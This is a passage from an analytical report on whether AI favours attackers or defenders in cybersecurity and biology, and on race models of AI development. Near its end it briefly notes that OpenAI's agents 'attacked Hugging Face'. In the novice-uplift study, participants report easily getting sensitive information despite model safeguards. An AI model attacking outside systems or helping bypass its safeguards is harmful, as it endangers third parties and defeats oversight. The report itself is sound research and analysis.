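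This is some of the best evidence that protection reaches people late. In most of the additional cases, a patch existed but the victims had not installed it. The evidence also complicates the case for ever faster disclosure, because each announcement informs attackers and defenders at the same time, and the attackers may read it more closely.

VulnCheck's figures on speed are mixed. The median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the firm's list of exploited flaws fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the number of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication stayed at roughly 200, and the share of listed flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. Another security firm, Rapid7, found that 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation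 starts within a week of disclosure*). A median of 80 days and a majority within a week cannot both describe the same set of flaws, so neither figure is strong evidence on its own.

The 1.4% figure has several other weaknesses, including its timing. If a flaw typically takes 80 days to reach the list, many flaws published in September and October 2026 had not had time to reach it by mid-November. These recent flaws made up an unusually large part of the year's total because publication was speeding up, so the share looks lower than it will eventually be.

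The number of published flaws has also changed in meaning. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, so published records have grown partly for administrative reasons that do not affect the count of exploited flaws. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, deliberately does not divide exploited flaws by published ones. The count of exploited flaws is also uncertain. Zero Day Clock found 674 newly listed exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, while Google counted 141 for the same months, apparently because Google included only flaws that had also become public in that period.

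Nobody sees every attack, either. Much of the evidence comes from decoy computers that researchers connect to the internet and watch. The decoys behind Zero Day Clock's weekly figures have recorded attacks on only a quarter of the flaws that attackers are known to have used. The share is 2% for flaws in operating systems and zero for flaws in Apple products.

The share also treats all flaws alike. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that half of AI-discovered flaws let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. Google's count of high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, though these were still only 3% of the total. The share also ignores how many victims each flaw has, so a flaw in an obscure program counts as much as one in half the world's websites.

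PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, nearly became the bad case. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass exploitation.

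Defenders can reasonably count this as a success, since they found the flaws with AI and the feared wave of attacks had not come after five days. That may be because attackers were slower than expected, or because enough sites patched or blocked access in time. Such a quick response would be harder to rely on in future, since it requires site owners to have someone available who can act within hours.

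### Organisations that cannot keep up

Most organisations have nobody like that. Murphy and Stone call the well-staffed ones "leading-edge" and the rest "trailing-edge". Leading-edge companies such as Google expect attacks from foreign governments, spend accordingly, and can adopt new defensive techniques soon after researchers publish them. Trailing-edge organisations run old software, have few security staff, and tend to spend more only after a successful attack. The UK government found that only 40% of British businesses had adopted two-factor log-ins and only 19% had given any staff cybersecurity training in the past year, although both measures are much older than today's AI models.

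AI therefore helps the two groups differently. A company that already scans its code and installs patches automatically can add an AI scanner and benefit within weeks. A firm that has not installed last year's patches would mainly get a longer list of flaws it has not fixed, while attackers can benefit from their own tools whether or not the firm acts. Murphy and Stone add that catching up with today's best defenders will not be enough, because attackers will be able to develop exploits sooner than they do now.

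A small firm that uses Apple devices or keeps its data on Google's servers gets part of those companies' security without having to understand it. But many firms also run their own software, or products from small suppliers, which the large companies do not protect.

Zero Day Clock's figures are roughly what one would expect if well-resourced defenders were keeping up and poorly resourced ones were falling behind. Most operating systems come from large companies or well-supported projects, and the number of flaws in them newly listed as exploited barely changed between 2021 and the first eight months of 2026, from 6.9 to 7.3 a month. Over the same period, the number in website-publishing software and its plug-ins, many of which are made by small developers, rose from 6.1 to 25.8 a month. Better detection may account for part of that rise, and the trend began before AI was much good at finding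 flaws.

In November 2026 more than 100 flaws became public in OpenEMR, free software that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use to keep patients' records. Many were disclosed through the firm VulnCheck, which set up decoy copies of the software in seven countries. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers began to exploit five of the flaws within 24 hours, and that the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks over the next 23 days. The attacks came from only 12 internet addresses, which suggests a handful of attackers, and attacks on decoys do not show how many real clinics were harmed.

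In early December, none of the OpenEMR flaws was on the US government's list of exploited flaws, which is meant to help organisations with little time decide what to patch first. A clinic that relied on the list would have had no warning about the software that holds its patients' records. Verizon's 26% figure also covers only flaws on the list.

### Encryption: a replacement that exists but is not yet in place

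The protection lag can be long even when the defence already exists and defenders get an early warning. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms and withholds the methods. The companies had told the US government first, and say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

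Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The agency saw no immediate threat. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

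A replacement is available. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are encryption methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. Installing them everywhere is slow, even for the best-equipped organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong and employ excellent engineers, have brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" theirs. A hospital or a small bank often cannot begin until its suppliers have finished.

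Delay also does more harm here than with an ordinary patch. Anyone who has stored a copy of an encrypted message can read it if the old encryption method later fails, even if the sender has since adopted a new standard. A bank that switches in 2029 would protect its messages from then on but not the ones it sent in 2026.

The two companies are giving defenders time by withholding their methods, much as Toner's adaptation buffer would, but nobody knows how much time. Two laboratories reached this point separately, so a third may soon do the same, and it may not announce what it finds.

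### Whether defenders win in the end

None of this refutes the view that defenders will eventually win. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues that the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favours defence. He is replying to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one superhuman AI overpowers humanity. His view is more optimistic than that of many security professionals, who think the best anyone can do is patch flaws quickly as they turn up.

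Buterin grants that an attacker with sole access to a superhuman flaw-finding tool would find plenty to exploit. But he argues that if such tools are openly available, developers can run them on every change and remove the flaws before releasing the software. He also points to a decline in flaws per thousand lines of code, and to better ways of isolating programs so that a flaw in one does not endanger the rest.

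If this works, it removes the weakest step in the chain. A flaw that developers remove before release needs no disclosure deadline or patch, so its protection lag is zero, and the clinic with no security staff is as safe from it as Google. The steps that depend on people would then matter only for software already in use, and the danger would last as long as people kept using that software.

Buterin allows two exceptions. Some flaws arise because people's intentions are complicated, so a program can work as written and still do the wrong thing. And where security is not critical, developers will probably use their gains to write more software rather than safer software. He thinks neither exception covers the systems that keep people alive. OpenEMR makes this a little doubtful, because the clinic records it holds matter a great deal to patients, but it has far fewer resources behind it than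 a major operating system. The trend in flaws is also weak support, because it comes from an AI-generated survey and assumes top-quality security practice, which trailing-edge organisations lack.

Buterin concedes that this view is more optimistic than the mainstream expert view. He also writes in the same essay that superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, so his optimism is not an argument for racing.

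Google's security business expects a similar outcome but worries more about the transition. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, predicts that developers will build AI flaw-finding into their work and that code will become harder to exploit than ever, but calls the period before then "a critical window of risk". On this view, the 2026 figures are compatible with Buterin's endgame.

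*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two economists at the US Federal Reserve, models attackers and defenders whose AI improves together, in a financial system where many institutions depend on the same AI model. In the model, defenders have to improve their monitoring each time attackers improve, while removing a dangerous capability outright protects against every future attacker. For disasters that hit the whole system at once, the attacker's advantage grows as AI advances unless prevention is structural. The model's numbers are illustrative, so they can't be used to estimate the size of the effect.

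This account is consistent with Buterin's on prevention, since the developers he describes remove flaws instead of watching for intruders. The two accounts could differ on the shared AI model. If most of the world's developers relied on one model to find flaws, whatever it missed would remain in everyone's software, where an attacker with a different tool might find it.

Both views predict the record number of flaws in 2026, so it does not settle which is right. If Buterin is right, AI is working through a large but finite stock of old flaws, and the count will fall once few are left. If he is wrong, developers are using AI to write new code so fast that new flaws replace the old ones. Counting flaws by the age of the code would help show which is happening. Buterin's view would gain support if software written and checked with AI had far fewer serious flaws after release, or if ever stronger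 models stopped finding flaws in a well-maintained program. AI has also begun to write mathematical proofs that a program lacks certain kinds of flaw, which would be stronger evidence, but only for the programs they cover.

The number of exploited flaws would also have to fall, not just their share of the total. The flat figures for operating systems mildly support Buterin's view, as does the falling proportion of flaws that attackers use by the day of publication. The figures for website plug-ins count against it so far. A sustained fall in the plug-in figures would be especially strong evidence for his view, because it would mean that protection had reached people who never had the staff to install it themselves.

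## Biology: protection that has to be built and installed

A software company can copy a patch to a million computers for almost nothing, but each vaccine dose or air filter has to be manufactured, delivered, and administered or installed. AI that speeds up research may do little for these slower steps, so the protection lag is likely to be especially long in biology.

### A pathogen spreads by itself

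In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei describes an asymmetry between biological attack and defence. An attacker only has to start an outbreak once, because a contagious pathogen then spreads from person to person without further effort. Defenders have to notice the outbreak and then quickly organise vaccines and treatment for very large numbers of people.

Delay therefore does more harm than the earlier calculation of unanswered capabilities, *r* × *L*, suggests. If infections double every five days, each original infection becomes about 1,000 after 50 days and about a million after 100. Responding in 50 days instead of 100 would make the outbreak about a thousand times smaller. Real outbreaks slow down as people stay at home or become immune, so these figures are too high, but the early weeks still matter far more than the later ones. Accelerationists can also use this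 point, since an AI that shortened the response by a few weeks could save many lives.

*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises a 2025 report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the research institute RAND. The report lists five asymmetries between attack and defence in biology, including speed of spread. Four favour the attacker, and the fifth barely favours the defender. Broad-spectrum defences, which work against many pathogens, could shift the balance towards defenders because they could prepare them without knowing which pathogen to expect.

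Despite all this, successful biological attacks are extremely rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, who points out that most people do not want to commit terrorism. The few who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack. Amodei worries that AI will supply the expertise, which would remove a protection that societies never had to build.

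The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, does not conclude whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in biology. It describes the evidence that AI gives real-world help to would-be weapon makers as "mixed", and the effect on overall risk as substantially uncertain. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. By contrast, a survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. Bengio and colleagues also expect AI to be important for defence, through better detection of pathogens and faster development of vaccines and drugs.

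### Whether AI helps novices

Two studies published in February 2026 tested how much AI helps people with little or no laboratory experience, and their results look contradictory.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Expert scores were available for four of the eight problem sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of those four. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

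This study did not measure laboratory work. Its sample was smaller than it looks, because ten people did all the work on six of the eight sets. Participants also knew whether they were in the AI group.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that stood in for producing a virus. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce.

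The AI group did get further through most of the procedures. Combining the results across tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI slightly hindered them, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so the trial did not test whether a novice could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project. It also did not measure the worst case, because the participants had only four hours of training in using AI and the models have improved since.

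One way to reconcile the two studies is that AI gives people knowledge, but laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that this explains less than it first appeared to. With colleagues from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, they re-examined the AI conversations and laboratory notebooks from the trial. In one task, the hands-on work could succeed only if participants first made the right choices at a computer. The original analysis implied that 56 people in the AI group had done so, but the notebooks showed that at most 29 had used choices that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% it first appeared to be.

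The AI models in the 2025 trial often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They therefore think a new trial could find a larger effect. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also from SecureBio, warn biosecurity professionals in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) add in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that models' recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. The trial is therefore a weak guide to today's models, though better advice does not by itself show that novices can do more in a laboratory.

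Forecasters expect that even a large improvement in laboratory skill would raise the risk of a human-caused outbreak less than proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that such an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. Their judgement deserves some caution, because forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core sequence in the 2025 trial.

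It may also be more important to watch trained scientists than novices. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which Anthropic found scientists using its Claude models for worrying biological research. A trained biologist can spot bad advice and already has the practical skills, but neither of the February studies tested how much AI helps such people. Premise 1, that AI strengthens attackers as well as defenders, is therefore plausible in biology but less well supported than in cybersecurity, where attackers already use AI.

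### Cleaner air, instant testing and stronger immunity

Vitalik Buterin accepts that AI could help an attacker make a biological weapon, but denies that this would let the attacker wipe out humanity. In his reply to the *AI 2027* scenario, he proposes that societies make it harder for any airborne disease to spread. Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light would clean the air. Automatic tests would tell people within hours that they were infected, and sensors would look for unfamiliar viruses in the environment. Treatments would strengthen people's immune systems.

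The effect of such measures depends on a disease's R0, the average number of people one case infects in a population with no immunity. If the measures bring that average below 1, the outbreak dies out. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has an R0 of around 15.

Buterin suggests that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate testing by 3 and stronger immunity by 1.5. Multiplied together, these would cut it by a factor of 18, taking an R0 of 15 down to about 0.8. He puts the combined reduction at perhaps 10 to 20 times, enough to stop even measles from spreading. These are rough guesses, but he thinks better technology could achieve much larger reductions.

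The calculation assumes that the measures are in place everywhere. If each instead covers half of all transmission, independently of the others, better air cuts that half to a quarter of its former level and leaves the other half unchanged. Then 62.5% of transmission remains, a reduction by a factor of only 1.6.

| Measure | Reduction if it covers all transmission | Reduction if it covers half |
|---|---|---|
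| Cleaner air | 4 | 1.6 |
| Immediate testing | 3 | 1.5 |
| Stronger immunity | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| All three together | 18 | 2.9 |
| What remains of an R0 of 15 | 0.8 | 5.2 |

The inventions are equally effective in both columns, but with half coverage each case still infects about five people, so the disease spreads rapidly. To bring an R0 of 15 below 1, each measure would have to cover about 97% of transmission.

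Assuming independence is also optimistic, because the places that can afford air filters can probably afford the tests. If all three measures cover the same half of transmission, together they reduce it by a factor of only 1.9, which lowers an R0 of 15 to about 8.

Partial coverage does much more against a less contagious disease. If R0 is 3, covering half of transmission independently with each measure brings it to just over 1. A few more installations would then stop the outbreak, and even without them, slower spread gives people more time to make a vaccine.

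Buterin agrees that many of these measures are unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world, but his reply concerns a scenario in which AI has transformed the economy by 2030. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by then, the second strongest can fit sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. He also thinks defence need not be perfect, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI from attempting it.

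This is a fair objection to the view that only attackers benefit from rapid progress. It is less reassuring about the years before robots can refit the world's buildings, when AI may be able to advise an attacker but contractors still have to install the filters. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson expected rolling out broad physical infrastructure to take several years, even with very advanced AI. Whether a hostile AI would allow the work is a separate question that depends on how far ahead of its rivals it is.

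Clean air has an advantage over vaccines because a filter works against pathogens that nobody has identified yet. If the filter is already running when an outbreak begins, the protection lag is zero, as it is when developers remove a software flaw before release.

### What is in place now

DNA-synthesis screening has recently advanced more than the other measures that could make an attack harder or an outbreak smaller. Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. Screening means checking orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens and confirming that customers have a legitimate purpose. It has to be installed in far fewer places than clean-air equipment, because screening by a limited number of suppliers can protect everyone else.

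On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new screening policy, 15 months after the deadline in its own executive order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) describes the terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must use screening software that a government standards agency has tested. The policy also covers machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

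Buyers without federal funding are exempt, and the standards agency's work depends on available funding. NTI, a nuclear and biological security non-profit, wants Congress to extend the rules to all suppliers, and bills to do so are before both chambers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She thinks American rules could spread abroad without a treaty because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

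Disease surveillance is further from what Buterin has in mind. He points out that PCR, the standard lab test for viruses, finds only genetic sequences that testers already know to look for, so detecting an unfamiliar virus requires more complex techniques. Harvard's Belfer Center finds that public health systems often identify threats only after they begin to spread. RAND (2025) examined scenarios that would challenge existing American defences, including a lethal outbreak that spreads too fast for countermeasures and a silent one that is hard to detect.

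The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for investment in AI to look for unusual patterns in data on people, animals, plants and the environment. It also recommends that the government build the means to test AI models' biological capabilities before a crisis. These are proposals for future investment, and they give little indication of how much protection the public already has.

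Cleaner indoor air depends on the largest number of separate decisions. In 2023 ASHRAE, an American engineering society that writes ventilation standards, published one for limiting airborne infection in buildings. It specifies what to install, but each owner decides whether to follow it unless a local authority adopts it as law. The owners of schools, offices, shops and homes would all have to act before coverage approached 97%.

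### Whether societies prepare in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, doubts that societies will build such defences in time. He asked in the same discussion, before he had read Buterin's essay, why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He argued that societies often fail to act even after a disaster. For example, Covid-19 did not end laboratory research that makes pathogens more dangerous, let alone bring "massive investment in fast preemptive defenses".

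The Covid vaccines show that biological protection can be developed and put into use quickly. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days. Britain began vaccinating the public on 8 December, less than 11 months after the sequence was published. The mumps vaccine, often cited as the previous record, had taken about four years.

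This shows that societies can act very quickly once a disaster has begun, which Yudkowsky did not deny. By the day of that first British injection, Covid had already killed more than 1.5 million people. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Vaccine design had taken days, and testing, manufacturing and distribution took the rest of the time. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would therefore have saved only days, while one that greatly shortened trials or sped up factories could have saved months.

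The vaccines arrived quickly partly because scientists had spent years working on the underlying technology and on related coronaviruses. Governments also paid for factories and doses before they knew which vaccines would work. The research came before the pandemic, but the money for factories came after it began, which suggests that societies find it easier to prepare knowledge in advance than equipment.

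There are exceptions. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States bought enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, although nobody had attacked it with smallpox. The new DNA screening rules also precede any known attack with synthetic DNA. Hopkins attributes the political momentum behind them to national security concerns in both parties, support from industry and some biosecurity incidents. Societies can evidently prepare for an attack that has not happened, especially after a scare and when the measure involves a stockpile or a few companies.

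Clean air meets neither of those conditions. The equipment has to be installed in millions of buildings before the outbreak starts. A government that waited for the genetic sequence, as vaccine makers could in 2020, would be fitting filters while the disease spread.

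## Whether competitors in a race spend too little on protection

AI developers bear only part of the losses when their products do harm, so they have a weak incentive to pay for protection. Competition weakens that incentive further, because if a company spends three months making a model harder to misuse, a rival can use the time to get ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are delayed or hard to trace to their source.

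Only the loss of time depends on competition. A monopolist would also tend to ignore harm to outsiders, so evidence that developers neglect the public does not by itself show that racing causes the neglect.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI and safety precautions slow them down. Each team has a capability, which chance sets between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

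Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Cutting corners helps more when *µ*, the upper limit of capability, is small. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, which is decisive if capabilities range only up to 0.1 but matters little if they range up to 10.

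Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same level of safety, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's victory. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut raises the chance of disaster by *ε*. Teams stop cutting when the gain per unit of safety cut, *se*/*µ*, equals the loss, 1/*n*. This gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. If there are two teams and *e* and *µ* are both 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time.

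Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know more. In this table, *x* is a team's own capability and *Δ* is the leader's advantage over the runner-up. The last column applies when *µ* is small enough that no team chooses total safety.

| What teams know | Safety of the winner | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *µ*/(*en*) | 1 − *µ*/(*en*) |
| Their own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *nµ*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] |
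| Every team's capability | *Δ*/*e* | 1 − *µ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] |

Teams that know only their own capability take more risks if they are weak. If all capabilities are public, the leader takes just enough risk that the runner-up no longer gains by trying to overtake. With *µ* = 2, the full formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
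|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More hostility between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is large, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. When *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

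The risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind is tempted to cut corners on safety. But knowing every team's capability is sometimes safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 42% if all capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own.

Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for real companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. The trade-off that premise 3 depends on is also an assumption, built in by subtracting safety from a team's score. If safety work made a product more useful, teams would have less reason to skimp on it. The model also excludes outsiders. Including them would not change the teams' choices, but it would make those choices look worse.

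### Luck, and disasters caused by the loser

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model of two rival states, a lead only improves a state's odds of winning, and it improves them more when the race is more decisive. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, and a 73% chance at 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of victory by more.

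Luck also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy. Public knowledge is more dangerous only when small leads decide the race. Otherwise it is safer, because states that discover they are far apart compete less. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would soon have hundreds. The United States rushed to catch up, but learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four.

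Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that only the winner could cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and his co-authors also considered races in which the loser's technology can cause one, which seems closer to AI, where several companies run powerful models at the same time. Each state then chooses less safety, because its own precautions prevent a smaller share of the danger. If enmity is at its maximum, neither state knows its own capability, and both states' precautions count equally, then each state chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions counted.

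A laggard may also deploy a dangerous technology before learning to use it safely. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a laggard waits until it has caught up with the leader if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. The danger of early use therefore comes mainly from capable laggards in very hostile rivalries.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares the effects of losing time and ignoring harm to others. In its model, three companies choose how much computing power to put into research, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Under a common rule, they would accept another month of delay if it cut the cumulative hazard by 0.25%. If each company counts only its own share of the hazard, the required cut rises to 0.75%. It rises to 8.3% when they also compete for a commercial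 prize.

So in this example the fear of losing to a rival matters far more than neglect of others' losses, partly because of how Gan set up the calculation. He assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research and that full-speed development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, then chose the strength of competition that would produce such a race. With a 25% risk, each company demands a cut of only 1.7%. The model also leaves out losses to the public, and including them would make the neglect of others' losses more important. Because Gan held safety effort fixed, his main result is that competitors move too fast, which is slightly different from premise 3.

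### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Whether trust could solve the problem depends on how dangerous racing is for the competitors themselves. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100. If both hold back, each has an even chance of winning and expects 50. A company that races alone raises its chance to 80%, but racing may also cause a disaster that leaves both with nothing. This invented example gives one company's expected winnings at two levels of danger:

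| | Disaster risk of 20% if one races, 35% if both do | Disaster risk of 50% if one races, 70% if both do |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 |
| It races alone | 64 | 40 |
| Both race | 32.5 | 15 |
| Only its rival races | 16 | 10 |

At the lower level of danger, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which both companies race and expect 32.5, although both would do better if both held back. Trust does not help, because a company that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by racing.

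At the higher level, a company does best to race if its rival races and to hold back if its rival holds back. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable, and companies that trust each other can reach mutual restraint, which is better for both. At an even higher level of danger, where joint racing carried an 85% risk, each company would hold back whatever its rival did.

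*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that companies face a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that accelerates may capture the whole market if others hold back and avoids becoming obsolete if they accelerate too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence is so dangerous that a race to build it is a trust dilemma. The papers disagree more about what the racers stand to lose than about strategy.

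*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found a similar pattern in a model of two companies that can change speed at any time. When the hazard is low, racing is stable and lasting mutual restraint is not. When it is moderate, both can be stable, and when it is high, racing is no longer stable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds that states are most likely to race when they are nearly level. When the gap is larger, a worried leader may pause while the laggard keeps going.

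In all these models, competitors care about a disaster only because it harms them. An accident that killed many people but left the developers' profits intact would not turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Trust between developers is therefore most useful against disasters that would ruin the developers too.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress, because a cheat can build up a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and his co-authors found ignorance safest, but the teams in their model choose only once, so information can tempt them without helping them enforce restraint. Companies that watch each other over months can respond to a breach by speeding up themselves. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) likewise notes that repeated dealings can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag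 hunt.

The executives who called for slower development in September 2026 may be in either game, since players in both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Their behavior when nobody can enforce their rivals' promises would be better evidence of which game they are in.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but made a setback more likely. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants took about as many risks at 90% as at 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more often when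 they were behind.

This fits the idea that people cut corners because of their rivals, but the researchers looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses failed. The effect of being behind was also statistically fragile. A setback harmed only the player who took the risk, so the experiment did not test whether players cared about harming outsiders.

### What the laboratories have done

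In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests on new models from months to days. The company replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, so the shorter time may not mean worse tests. In the same month OpenAI revised its safety policy so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This change is more direct evidence for premise 3, because it makes protection depend on what competitors do.

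The evidence from August 2026 is more ambiguous. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. The company's agents had attacked Hugging Face only weeks earlier. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as replying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

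According to both accounts, senior staff in different teams are responsible for different risks, but the accounts differ on whether the Preparedness team still exists. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so the episode is poor evidence that OpenAI cut its spending on safety. It may still matter if no single team now looks at all the risks together.

Days later, OpenAI said it was slowing the development and release of new models because of security and alignment concerns (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*). This counts against the view that a company in a race can never slow down unless its rivals do too. But the announcement came soon after an embarrassing failure, when OpenAI had more reason than usual to fear the consequences of another.

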